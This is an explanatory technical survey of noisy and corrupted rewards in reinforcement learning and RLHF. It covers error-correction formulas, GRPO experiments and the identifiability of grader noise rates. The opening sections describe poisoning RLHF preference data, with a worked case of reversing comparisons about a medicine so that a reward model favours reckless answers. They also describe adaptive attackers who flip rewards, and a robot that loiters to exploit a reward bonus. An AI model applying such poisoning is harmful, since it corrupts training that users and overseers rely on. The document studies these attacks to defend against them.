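In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), language models learn from human comparisons, and attackers can insert or reverse some of these comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies this threat for models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes RankPoison, an attack on the reward models used in RLHF. It also notes that existing attacks that reverse preferences are limited because they depend on getting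 contaminated data into the training set and use trigger patterns that defenders may be able to detect.

An attacker who targets only one subject can succeed by altering a very small share of the data. Suppose a data set has 10,000 comparisons, of which 200 concern a particular medicine, and annotators prefer the cautious answer in 180 of those 200. An attacker who reverses 81 of the 180 leaves 99 judgments for the cautious answer and 101 against it. This alters 0.81 percent of the data, and a reward model that learned about the medicine only from those 200 comparisons would now slightly favour the reckless answer. If random errors reversed the same share of all the comparisons, support for the cautious answer would fall only from 90 to about 89 percent.

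A real reward model also generalises from other subjects. This could weaken the attack, because comparisons on other subjects still favour caution, or spread the damage to related medicines. The language model must then learn from the altered scores before its answers change. The effect therefore depends on more than the share of altered data, and a measurement for one subject may not hold for another.

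Because the altered judgments are concentrated in comparisons about the medicine, designers would find more of them by checking those comparisons than by sampling the whole set. A random sample of 100 comparisons from the whole set would contain fewer than one altered judgment on average, while a sample of 20 about the medicine would contain about eight. The checkers would still have to tell altered judgments apart from honest disagreement.

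### Can a confusion matrix describe an attacker?

Wang and colleagues argue that assuming a confusion matrix isn't very restrictive, even if the noise is adversarial. Their example is an attacker who reverses the rewards from a sensor. The argument holds if the attacker reverses rewards at a fixed rate instead of choosing which ones to alter. If he flips each reward with probability 0.3, whatever the agent does, the matrix fully describes the noise, and designers who know the matrix can correct the average reward.

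The matrix fails against the attacker who deletes a third of the better arm's 1s. Over a million rounds, the two arms produce about 500,000 true 1s and he deletes about 550 of them, so the average false-negative rate is 0.11 percent and the false-positive rate is 0. Correcting for these rates raises the better arm's apparent average from 0.4 to 0.4004 and the worse arm's from 0.5 to 0.5006. The average rates are accurate, but the agent still chooses the wrong arm. A separate matrix for each arm would solve this problem, because the false-negative rate is one third for the better arm and 0 for the other.

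Even separate matrices fail if the attacker responds to what the agent has learned. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling panels that redirect radio signals, describes an attacker who knows the environment and the learning algorithm. Whenever the agent is doing well, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it, so the agent learns that its successful actions are harmful.

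If he did the same with rewards of 0 and 1, designers who measured the noise early in training would find no errors. Once the agent's performance crossed his threshold, every reward would be wrong. Wang and colleagues' method re-estimates the rates from recent rewards, so its estimates would lag behind the change. By the time they caught up, the agent's performance might have dropped below the threshold again, and the new estimate would also be out of date.

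Averaging over the whole period can be just as misleading. If the agent spends half its time above the threshold and the mix of true rewards is the same in both halves, both noise rates average 0.5 and Youden's J is 0. The confusion matrix then implies that the observed rewards carry no information, although anyone who knew the attacker's rule could recover every true reward from them.

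## What random errors do to learning and how they are corrected

Random errors follow a fixed confusion matrix, so they don't react to the agent's progress as an attacker might. Designers who know the matrix can usually correct the average reward for these errors. The need for this correction depends largely on whether the agent can choose how many rewards it collects.

### A smaller gap and a constant bonus

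On average, a good answer earns 1 − ρ1 and a bad one earns ρ0. The difference between the two is Youden's J, so the earlier formula for the average observed reward shortens to

average of r̃ given r* = ρ0 + J r*.

Random errors therefore shrink the gap between good and bad from 1 to J, and add a constant bonus of ρ0 to every reward.

Suppose a language model can use method A, which gives a correct answer 60 percent of the time, or method B, which gives one 50 percent of the time. A grader with the same error rates as the cleaning robot's camera, ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, gives an average reward of 0.62 for A and 0.55 for B. The gap in average reward is J times the gap in accuracy, so the better method gets more reward as long as J is above 0. If J is 0, both methods get the same average reward, and if J is negative, the worse one gets more.

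A smaller gap takes more data to detect. The gap between A and B reaches twice its standard error after about 200 tries of each method with true rewards, and after about 390 with observed rewards. The number of tries grows by a factor of roughly 1/J², which is 2.04 for J = 0.7.

### When the agent can collect the bonus

Over an episode of T steps, the average observed total is

ρ0 T + J × (true total).

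The second part ranks policies correctly, but the first part favours long episodes.

Suppose a robot has to find its charging station. Reaching the station gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step has a true reward of 0, but a faulty sensor reports a reward of 1 on 5 percent of these steps. The sensor never misses the station, so J is 0.95. A robot that walks to the station in 10 steps receives 9 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.45 on average. A robot that loiters for 200 steps, until its time runs out, receives 10 on average, although its true reward is 0. Loitering yields more than the direct walk after 30 steps. A robot that loiters for 199 steps and enters the station on the 200th receives the most, with an average of 10.95.

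Discounting can prevent this. With a discount factor of γ, endless loitering is worth ρ0/(1 − γ), so a robot next to the station should enter it only if 1 − ρ1 is larger. With γ = 0.9, loitering is worth 0.5 and the robot enters, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth 5 and the robot stays outside.

In CartPole, random errors create a penalty instead of a bonus. When Wang and colleagues changed 70 percent of the +1 rewards to −1, the average reward per step was −0.4, even though J was 0.3. Keeping the pole up for the full 200 steps then gave an average total reward of −80, compared with −4 for dropping it after 10 steps. Four of the five algorithms trained on these rewards averaged less than 20 out of a possible score of 200.

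### The corrected reward

To undo the errors, we can solve the formula for r*. The corrected reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ0) / J.

For the camera, an observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.143, and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. The corrected reward then averages 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 for scrubbing and 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0 for any other step. These averages match the true rewards, although no individual corrected reward does. Wang and colleagues adapted this method from research by Natarajan and colleagues (2013) on mislabelled training data.

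At the charging station, an observed 1 stays at 1 and an observed 0 becomes −0.053. The average reward for loitering is now 0, and the reward for reaching the station is 1. In CartPole, each observed +1 becomes 5.67 and each observed −1 stays at −1, so the average reward per step is again 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.

With more than two reward levels, random errors can change the ranking of single answers. Suppose a grader awards 0, 1 or 2 points. It is always right about answers that deserve 0 or 1, but it gives 0 to 60 percent of those that deserve 2. The best answers then average 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point that mediocre answers receive. The confusion matrix C is:

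| True reward | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each row gives an equation in which the corrected rewards, weighted by the row's probabilities, average to the true reward. The first two rows leave 0 and 1 unchanged. In the last row, 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × r̂ must equal 2, so an observed 2 becomes 5. In matrix form, the corrected rewards are the inverse of C times the list of true reward levels. The correction fails if C is not invertible, for example when two true levels produce the same mixture of observed rewards.

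### What noise costs in variance and samples

Dividing by J multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/J². If both error rates are 45 percent, J is 0.1 and the corrected rewards have a standard deviation of about 5, although their averages are 0 and 1. Even a small error rate matters when errors add up over a long episode. In the charging station example, the corrected total for 200 steps of loitering has a standard deviation of 3.2, and about four in ten loitering episodes still total more than 1.

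For rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of corrected rewards is at most M²/det(C)², where M is the number of reward levels and det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. With two levels, this limit is 4/J². It is loose, because the corrected rewards then take only two values, 1/J apart, so their variance is at most 1/(4J²), a sixteenth of the limit.

They also limit the number of samples Q-learning needs. In their analysis, the agent can sample any action in any state as often as it likes, and updates its values in T rounds. To come within ε of the best policy's value in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of samples of order

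S × A × T × log(S × A × T / δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Noise therefore multiplies this bound by 1/det(C)², which is about 2 for J = 0.7, 11 for J = 0.3 and 100 for J = 0.1. If the error rates differ between states, designers can keep a separate matrix for each state, and the state with the smallest determinant then sets the bound. With enough samples and the usual conditions on the learning rate, Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the best policy.

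The correction widens the gap between good and bad answers by the same factor as the scatter, so it doesn't change how many samples are needed to show which of two answers is better. Designers who find the scatter too large can mix observed and corrected rewards, which trades some bias for less variance. For the camera, an equal mixture gives a reward of 0.95 for scrubbing and 0.1 for other steps.

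### Experiments on CartPole and Atari

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on CartPole with five algorithms, each trained for 10,000 steps. The agents didn't know the noise rates and estimated them from repeated rewards in similar situations. Some agents used the average of recent rewards to reduce variance, either instead of the correction or with it. The table gives average scores when 70 percent of the rewards were wrong.

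| Algorithm | Neither | Averaging only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 56.6 | 71.1 | 172.1 | 182.3 |
| Cross-entropy method | 19.2 | 16.1 | 83.0 | 79.5 |
| SARSA | 12.6 | 13.2 | 174.4 | 178.9 |
| DQN | 17.2 | 15.6 | 189.3 | 195.9 |
| Dueling DQN | 11.8 | 14.7 | 191.3 | 194.2 |

Averaging alone did little because it only gives the agent a steadier estimate of the wrong average, −0.4 per step. After the correction restored the right average, averaging slightly improved four of the five scores.

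At a noise rate of 30 percent, the average reward per step is still positive, and the correction mattered much less for most algorithms. Q-learning scored 134.9 without the correction, 161.1 with it, and 140.4 with averaging alone. In some settings with light noise, agents learned faster from corrected rewards than from true ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the added randomness made the agents explore more, but each score comes from only a few training runs.

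The Atari experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimization), trained for 50 million steps per game, or 30 million in Pong. With estimated noise rates, the correction raised the combined score on five games by 81 percent at a noise level of 0.3 and by 649 percent at 0.7. The combined score gives most weight to games with high scores, and results varied between games. At 0.3, the score in Carnival rose from 920 to 4,094, but in Seaquest it fell from 409 to 262.

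Wang and colleagues tested the correction in Pong at noise levels from 0.6 to 0.9, where most points won were recorded as lost and most points lost as won, and it still worked. With two reward levels, reversing 70 percent of each makes J equal to −0.4, and dividing by a negative J restores the correct order of the rewards. An observed 1 becomes −0.75 and an observed 0 becomes 1.75.

### How noise changes the share of wrong answers

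A language model usually receives one reward per answer, so it can't collect more bonuses by prolonging an episode. GRPO also subtracts the group average, which removes the bonus altogether. That leaves J, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what it does to p, the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)².

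Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The average observed reward is q = 1 − ρ1 − Jp, and σ = √(q(1 − q)).

The equation combines three steps. First, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. Second, the update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer by this gap times p(1 − p), which is small if nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Third, converting the change in log-odds into a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again.

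The sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards 0.
- If J is 0, it has no tendency to move either way.
- If J is below 0, it grows towards 1.

If all of the model's answers are wrong at first, p stays at 1 even with a perfect grader, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. The equation describes average behaviour for small updates, but real groups contain only a few answers, so p fluctuates around the predicted path. Rad and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several right and several wrong ways to answer. The sign of J still determines whether p rises or falls, but the most common correct method displaces the other correct ones, while the wrong methods become more equally common.

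The speed depends on σ as well as J, and σ varies with the kind of error. The table gives the speed implied by the equation as a share of the speed with a perfect grader. J is 0.7 throughout.

| Share of answers that are wrong | False positives only (ρ0 = 0.3) | False negatives only (ρ1 = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 84% |
| 90% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 10% | 82% | 43% |

On hard questions, false positives slow learning much more than false negatives do, because they cause most rewards to go to wrong answers. On easy questions, false negatives slow learning more. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² without false negatives, but only as 1/t with them, where t is time.

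Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays the final result without changing it. This no longer holds if training includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the reward, so the model ends up with more wrong answers than it would without noise, however long training lasts.

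### A test with Python programs

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with eight answers per group and no drift penalty. Unit tests supplied the true rewards, and they randomly reversed the verdicts on individual answers. They measured success on 594 other problems after two passes through the training data, and averaged five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems.

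| ρ0 | ρ1 | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed near J = 0, as predicted. The two settings with J = 0.3 also fit the equation. For a model that gets about 13 percent of answers right, the equation predicts that learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives as with false positives, though this prediction is rough because the problems differ in difficulty.

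Training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that noise leaves the final result unchanged. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the runs would have ended.

The collapse at J = −0.1 is also more severe than one would expect from such a small negative value. One possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that the model may write longer answers as it gets worse. The training software gives 0 to any answer over the length limit, so longer answers would add false negatives and push J further down.

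### Two corrections for language models

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct a verifier's random errors. Their backward correction replaces each observed reward with r̂, which requires both ρ0 and ρ1. Their forward correction requires only ρ1, because it multiplies the update for each accepted answer by ρ1 and the update for each rejected answer by ρ1 − 1.

With ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. A correct answer gets an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong answer gets 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update therefore makes wrong answers less likely and has no direct effect on correct ones. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, lowering those of wrong answers raises those of correct ones, so the model moves in the same direction as it would with the true rewards. The false-positive rate affects only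 the size of the step. The forward correction avoids dividing by J, so its weights never become large.

The usual form of GRPO cancels the backward correction. Subtracting ρ0 from every reward lowers the group average by ρ0, and dividing the rewards by J also divides their standard deviation by J. In the earlier group of four, the verifier accepted the answer 1/3 and rejected the other three, which gave the accepted answer an advantage of 1.73. The corrected rewards of 1.143 and −0.286 have an average of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.619, so the advantage is again 1.072/0.619 = 1.73. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

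It is less clear why the corrections should help. The forward weight is the observed reward minus 1 − ρ1, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of a REINFORCE update on single answers. So if the errors are random and J is positive, the average update is in the right direction even without correction. The corrections can still change the size and variance of the updates. They also remove GRPO's normalisation, which may account for part of any gain over ordinary GRPO.

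Cai and colleagues found gains from correction. With artificial error rates of ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, training with either correction worked nearly as well as training on true rewards. In a second experiment, they used the real errors of a rule-based checker and estimated ρ1 by having a small language model recheck some of the checker's rejections. The table gives average success on six sets of mathematics problems.

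| Model | Untrained | Checker alone | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 43.1% |

The gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points are modest but appear in all four models. However, a real checker's errors depend on the answer's format, so this experiment tests more than the theory of random errors.

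### How much random noise is tolerable

Researchers disagree about how much random noise a language model can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent random errors reduced performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

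The studies disagree partly because they flip different things. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares several kinds of flip on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward is the share of tests an answer passes. Some runs reversed the test results for a whole group of answers, and others reversed them separately for each answer. The table shows the final rewards at a 10 percent flip rate, measured with the correct tests on 90 validation problems.

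| Model | No flips | Whole groups | Single answers | Single test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.864 |

All three kinds of flip change the average reward of an answer in the same way, but they affect comparisons within a group differently. Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Reversing every reward in the group reverses all four signs. If this happens to 10 percent of groups, each answer's average advantage is 0.8 times its true value, so the update still points in the right direction on average. Reversing only one answer's reward changes the group's average reward and standard deviation, which also changes the advantages of the other three answers.

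Whole-group flips also have no effect when every answer in the group is wrong, because all the answers receive 1 instead of 0 and every advantage is still zero. If the grader instead flips each reward independently with a 10 percent probability, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57 percent chance of containing at least one false reward. The model then learns from differences in reward between answers that are all wrong. These updates cancel out on average, but they add variance.

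With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of clean training at flip rates up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but did much worse at 40 percent and above. These figures are imprecise. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The comparison of flip types is even less certain because most of the settings with smaller flips had only one or two runs.

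To compare studies that start from different models, we can divide the gain from noisy training by the gain from clean training:

| Study and model | What the noise flips | J | Share of clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of single answers | 0.8 | 95% |
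| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 20% of wrong answers, 10% of correct ones | 0.7 | 73% |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 70% of correct answers | 0.3 | 40% |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 70% of wrong answers | 0.3 | 23% |

In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping 10 percent of individual answers did about as much harm as flipping 30 percent of groups. But the type of flip can't explain all the differences in the table, because Rad and colleagues' model lost more than a quarter of its gain at J = 0.7.

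The length of training probably explains part of the rest. Rad and colleagues' model saw each problem only twice. Plesner and colleagues used just 374 training problems and drew new flips each time a problem came up again, so repeated passes could average out the errors. They also added no noise to the penalty for answers without a proper code block. Even at a flip rate of 50 percent, the model could learn to format its answers, and some of the measured improvement may come from better formatting.

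The effect of noise also depends on the training algorithm. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a drift penalty, which can turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss of performance. They also omitted the clipping rule that limits each update. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring it in a short test raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

The most likely explanation for Llama-3.1-8B's collapse is the model itself, because Lv and colleagues' Qwen model tolerated more noise. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama model was unstable even with clean rewards. Its validation reward peaked at 0.658 early in training and then fell to 0.505. Some Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, so success with them is weak evidence that other models would tolerate the same noise.

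Rad and colleagues found that false positives did more harm than false negatives. Plesner and colleagues could not compare the two, because they applied each kind of error to whole groups of answers. If either kind occurs alone in a group, every answer receives the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If both occur, all the advantages change sign. Swapping the two error rates therefore makes no difference, apart from the format penalty.

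### Corrections with the wrong rates

A correction relies on assumed error rates, which may be wrong. If designers assume ρ̂0 and ρ̂1, and Ĵ = 1 − ρ̂0 − ρ̂1, the average corrected reward is

(ρ0 − ρ̂0 + J r*) / Ĵ.

The table shows the result when the true rates are ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. The last column gives the standard deviation relative to that of the observed rewards.

| Assumed ρ0 and ρ1 | Average for good answers | Average for bad answers | Relative standard deviation |
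|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2 |

Good answers stay ahead of bad ones in every row, but overestimating the noise makes the updates larger and more erratic. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using wrong noise rates from this range. The backward correction worked well when they underestimated the total noise and got worse as they overestimated it. The forward correction was much less sensitive to errors in ρ1, which is consistent with ρ1 changing only the constant that the correction subtracts.

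A much larger mistake can reverse learning. If the assumed rates add up to more than 1 while the true J is positive, Ĵ is negative and bad answers get higher rewards than good ones. GRPO's normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it removes the size of the factor but keeps its sign.

When the agent controls the length of an episode, even a small error in the assumed ρ0 can matter. The sensor at the charging station has a true ρ0 of 5 percent. If the designers assume 3 percent, each step of loitering still earns about 0.02, so 200 steps earn 4.1, against 1.2 for the direct walk. Loitering earns more than the direct walk for any assumed rate below 4.5 percent. If the designers instead assume 7 percent, each step reduces the return by about 0.02, and a robot 100 steps from the station that can end the episode at any time gets a higher return by giving up.

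## Why rewards alone do not reveal the noise rates

To correct random errors, designers need the noise rates or a good guess at them. The training log records every reward the grader gave, but it isn't enough to determine these rates, because two graders with different noise rates can produce the same log if the model's true success rate also differs. Statisticians call such rates not identifiable, meaning that even an unlimited amount of this data would not determine them. Designers need other information, such as several independent gradings of each answer or a few answers whose true reward they know.

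### One equation and three unknowns

Suppose a verifier accepts half of a model's answers, and let c be the share of answers that are correct. The verifier accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

c (1 − ρ1) + (1 − c) ρ0 = 0.5.

This is one equation with three unknowns, and it has many solutions:

| ρ0 | ρ1 | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 62.5% |
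| 0.125 | 0 | 42.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 100% |

A million answers would fix the accepted share to within about 0.1 percentage points, but every row of the table would still fit.

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example for mislabelled training data, where the noise transition matrix corresponds to the confusion matrix. If 70 percent of the labels are positive, every case could be truly positive with 30 percent of the labels wrong, or 70 percent of cases could be truly positive with a false-negative rate of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 23.3 percent.

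Designers who know the noise transition matrix can solve for the success rate. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that when both are unknown, the data determine only their product.

Adding questions doesn't help identify the noise rates, because the model has a different unknown success rate on each one. Ten questions give ten equations but twelve unknowns, which are the ten success rates and the two noise rates.

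Limits on the noise rates narrow the range of possible success rates. If designers are sure that ρ0 is at most 5 percent and ρ1 at most 20 percent, and the verifier accepts half of the answers, the success rate must be between 47.4 and 62.5 percent.

### The mirror image

One ambiguity remains however many answers, questions or gradings designers collect. Suppose we exchange good and bad everywhere. The share of good behaviour changes from c to 1 − c, the false-positive rate becomes 1 − ρ1 and the false-negative rate becomes 1 − ρ0. For the cleaning robot, which spent 40 percent of its steps scrubbing in the kitchen, the two versions look like this:

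| | Scrubbing is good | Scrubbing is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a true reward of 1 | 40% | 60% |
| ρ0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Youden's J | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Kitchen steps with an observed reward of 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Hallway steps with an observed reward of 1 | 20% | 20% |

Every sequence of readings has the same probability in both columns, so no statistical test on the rewards can tell the columns apart. But J has opposite signs in the two columns, so the robot should act in the opposite way in each.

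For this reason, Liu and colleagues call noise rates identifiable if the data determine them "up to label permutation", meaning that the data need not determine which label is which. With three reward levels, the labels can be assigned in six ways.

Researchers usually exclude the mirror image by assumption. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that each label is more likely to be observed when it is the true label than when it isn't. For a verifier, this means that it is more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one, or equivalently that J is above 0. The assumption is reasonable for a checker written to recognise correct answers, and a person can usually confirm it by looking at a small sample of accepted and rejected answers, though this relies on the person's judgment rather than on the rewards.

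### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues use the same exchange to prove a theorem about whole environments. They let the true reward of each state be any value on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, and they allow every possible corruption function. Under these conditions, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof has six steps:

1. Take any environment and reverse its true rewards, so that a state worth 0.3 becomes worth 0.7.
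2. Adjust the corruption function to compensate. Whatever it used to do to a reward of 0.3 in that state, it now does to 0.7. Every state then has the same observed reward as before.
3. The agent receives the same observations in both environments, so it behaves in the same way.
4. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If the agent earns a total of G in the first environment over t steps, it earns t − G in the second.
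5. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the first environment. The worst policy there is the best in the second, where it earns t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the first environment and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the second.
6. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. M − m is also the largest regret that any policy can have in the first environment. Choosing the environment in which it is largest completes the proof.

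We can check this with the cleaning robot, which starts in the hallway and takes ten steps. It observes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hallway. Either these rewards are all correct or the camera reverses every one.

| Robot's behaviour | Regret if the rewards are correct | Regret if they are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the kitchen and stays | 0 | 9 |
| Stays in the hallway | 9 | 0 |
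| Flips a coin at every step | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Each row adds up to 9. The coin-flipping robot has the lowest worst-case regret, although it ignores its rewards completely.

The theorem is this pessimistic because it allows any corruption function, so designers can't rule out a camera that is wrong in every room in exactly the way that hides the mistake. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because without restrictions there is effectively no connection between observed and true rewards. They take it as a reason to state precisely how the two are related.

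The theorem also applies only to the worst case. If designers think there is a 1 percent chance that the camera reverses its rewards, sending the robot to the kitchen has an expected regret of 0.09, while flipping a coin still has a regret of 4.5.

Wang and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't contradict the theorem because it assumes that the confusion matrix is known. Their method for estimating the matrix instead assumes that the most common reward for an action is the correct one. They say that their positive results don't contradict the theorem because their errors follow a confusion matrix, but that condition isn't enough. Reversing every reward also follows a confusion matrix, with both noise rates equal to 1, and the theorem's proof still works if every state has to share one matrix.

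### Varying rewards and flipped rewards

Wang and colleagues estimate the noise rates by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same state. They treat the most common reward as the true one and count the others as errors. This works only if the true reward never varies. Otherwise, as with the two slot machines, a varying true reward can produce the same data as a fixed one that the grader sometimes flips.

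There are also explanations in between, in which the grader makes only some of the apparent errors. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) makes this point by splitting the noise matrix into a product of two matrices. For example, a grader that reverses 26 percent of its verdicts at random is equivalent to one that reverses 10 percent and then reverses 20 percent of the results. We can count the first set of reversals as the grader's errors or as part of the model's performance:

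| | Error rate of 26% | Error rate of 20% | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on question 1 | 80% | 74% | 64.4% |
| Success rate on question 2 | 30% | 34% | 40.4% |

The same substitution works for every other question, so a larger set of questions can't show which error rate is right.

A language model's answer normally has a fixed true reward, as Wang and colleagues' method requires. But the model seldom writes the same long answer twice, and a rule-based checker would give a repeated answer the same verdict, so repeating the check adds no information. Designers need graders whose errors on the same answer are independent of one another.

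### Three readings of the same answer

Suppose several graders read the same answer, and their errors are independent once we know whether the answer is correct. With two graders, there are four possible combinations of verdicts. Their probabilities add up to 1, so they provide three independent equations. If both graders have the same noise rates, the two combinations in which they disagree are equally likely, so only two independent equations remain.

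| Readings per answer | Same noise rates: equations and unknowns | Different noise rates: equations and unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 |

Liu and colleagues give an example in which two readings leave the rates undetermined. In the first explanation, 70 percent of answers are correct and both noise rates are 20 percent. In the second, 80 percent are correct, ρ0 is about 7 percent and ρ1 is about 24 percent. In both, each grader accepts 62 percent of answers, and both graders accept 46 percent. A third reading separates the two explanations:

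| Graders who accept, out of three | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 29.8% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 36.1% | 34.8% |

The differences are small, but a few hundred answers with three readings each would usually be enough to tell which explanation is right.

To calculate the rates, we need two further quantities. The covariance of two readings measures how much more often two graders accept the same answer than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. The third moment is the average product of all three graders' deviations from their average verdict. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives formulas for both, which simplify as follows when the graders have the same noise rates:

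covariance = c (1 − c) J²

third moment = c (1 − c) (1 − 2c) J³.

If the first explanation is true, the covariance is 0.46 − 0.62² = 0.0756 and the third moment is −0.0181. Dividing the square of the third moment by the cube of the covariance cancels J and leaves (1 − 2c)² / (c (1 − c)) = 0.762. This gives c (1 − c) = 0.21, so c is either 0.7 or 0.3. The covariance then gives J² = 0.36. Since the third moment is negative, J must be 0.6 if c is 0.7, and −0.6 if c is 0.3. These are the only two solutions, and they are mirror images of each other. The first has noise rates of 20 percent and the second 80 percent.

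Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of reward levels. If the readings are independent given the true label and follow the same matrix, three informative readings are necessary and sufficient to identify the matrix, apart from a relabelling. A reading is informative if the matrix is invertible, which for a verifier means J isn't 0.

Their proof uses a condition that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent. With K reward levels and n readings, the matrices are identifiable if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2K + n − 1. An invertible matrix has a Kruskal rank of K, so the ranks for three readings add up to 3K, which is at least the required 2K + 2 whenever there are two or more levels. For two readings they add up to 2K, one less than required. The example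 with 70 and 80 percent proves that two readings are too few, but failing Kruskal's condition doesn't, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

Kruskal's condition also requires each true reward level to occur. If every answer is correct, independent graders' verdicts are uncorrelated, just as they would be if the graders were guessing, and a third reading can't distinguish the two cases.

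Readings can also come from sources other than graders. Suppose the robot also records the current in its brush motor and the amount of dirt in its tank. If these two measurements and the camera's reading are independent given whether the robot is scrubbing, they can serve as three readings. Liu and colleagues prove that one noisy label is enough if there are at least as many informative features of this kind as possible labels. They tested this on photographs from ten classes, with 30 percent of the labels shifted to a neighbouring class. Features that a network had learned from noisy labels gave an average error of 14.5 percentage points per entry of the estimated matrix. Features from a method that separates independent properties reduced the error to 3.7 points.

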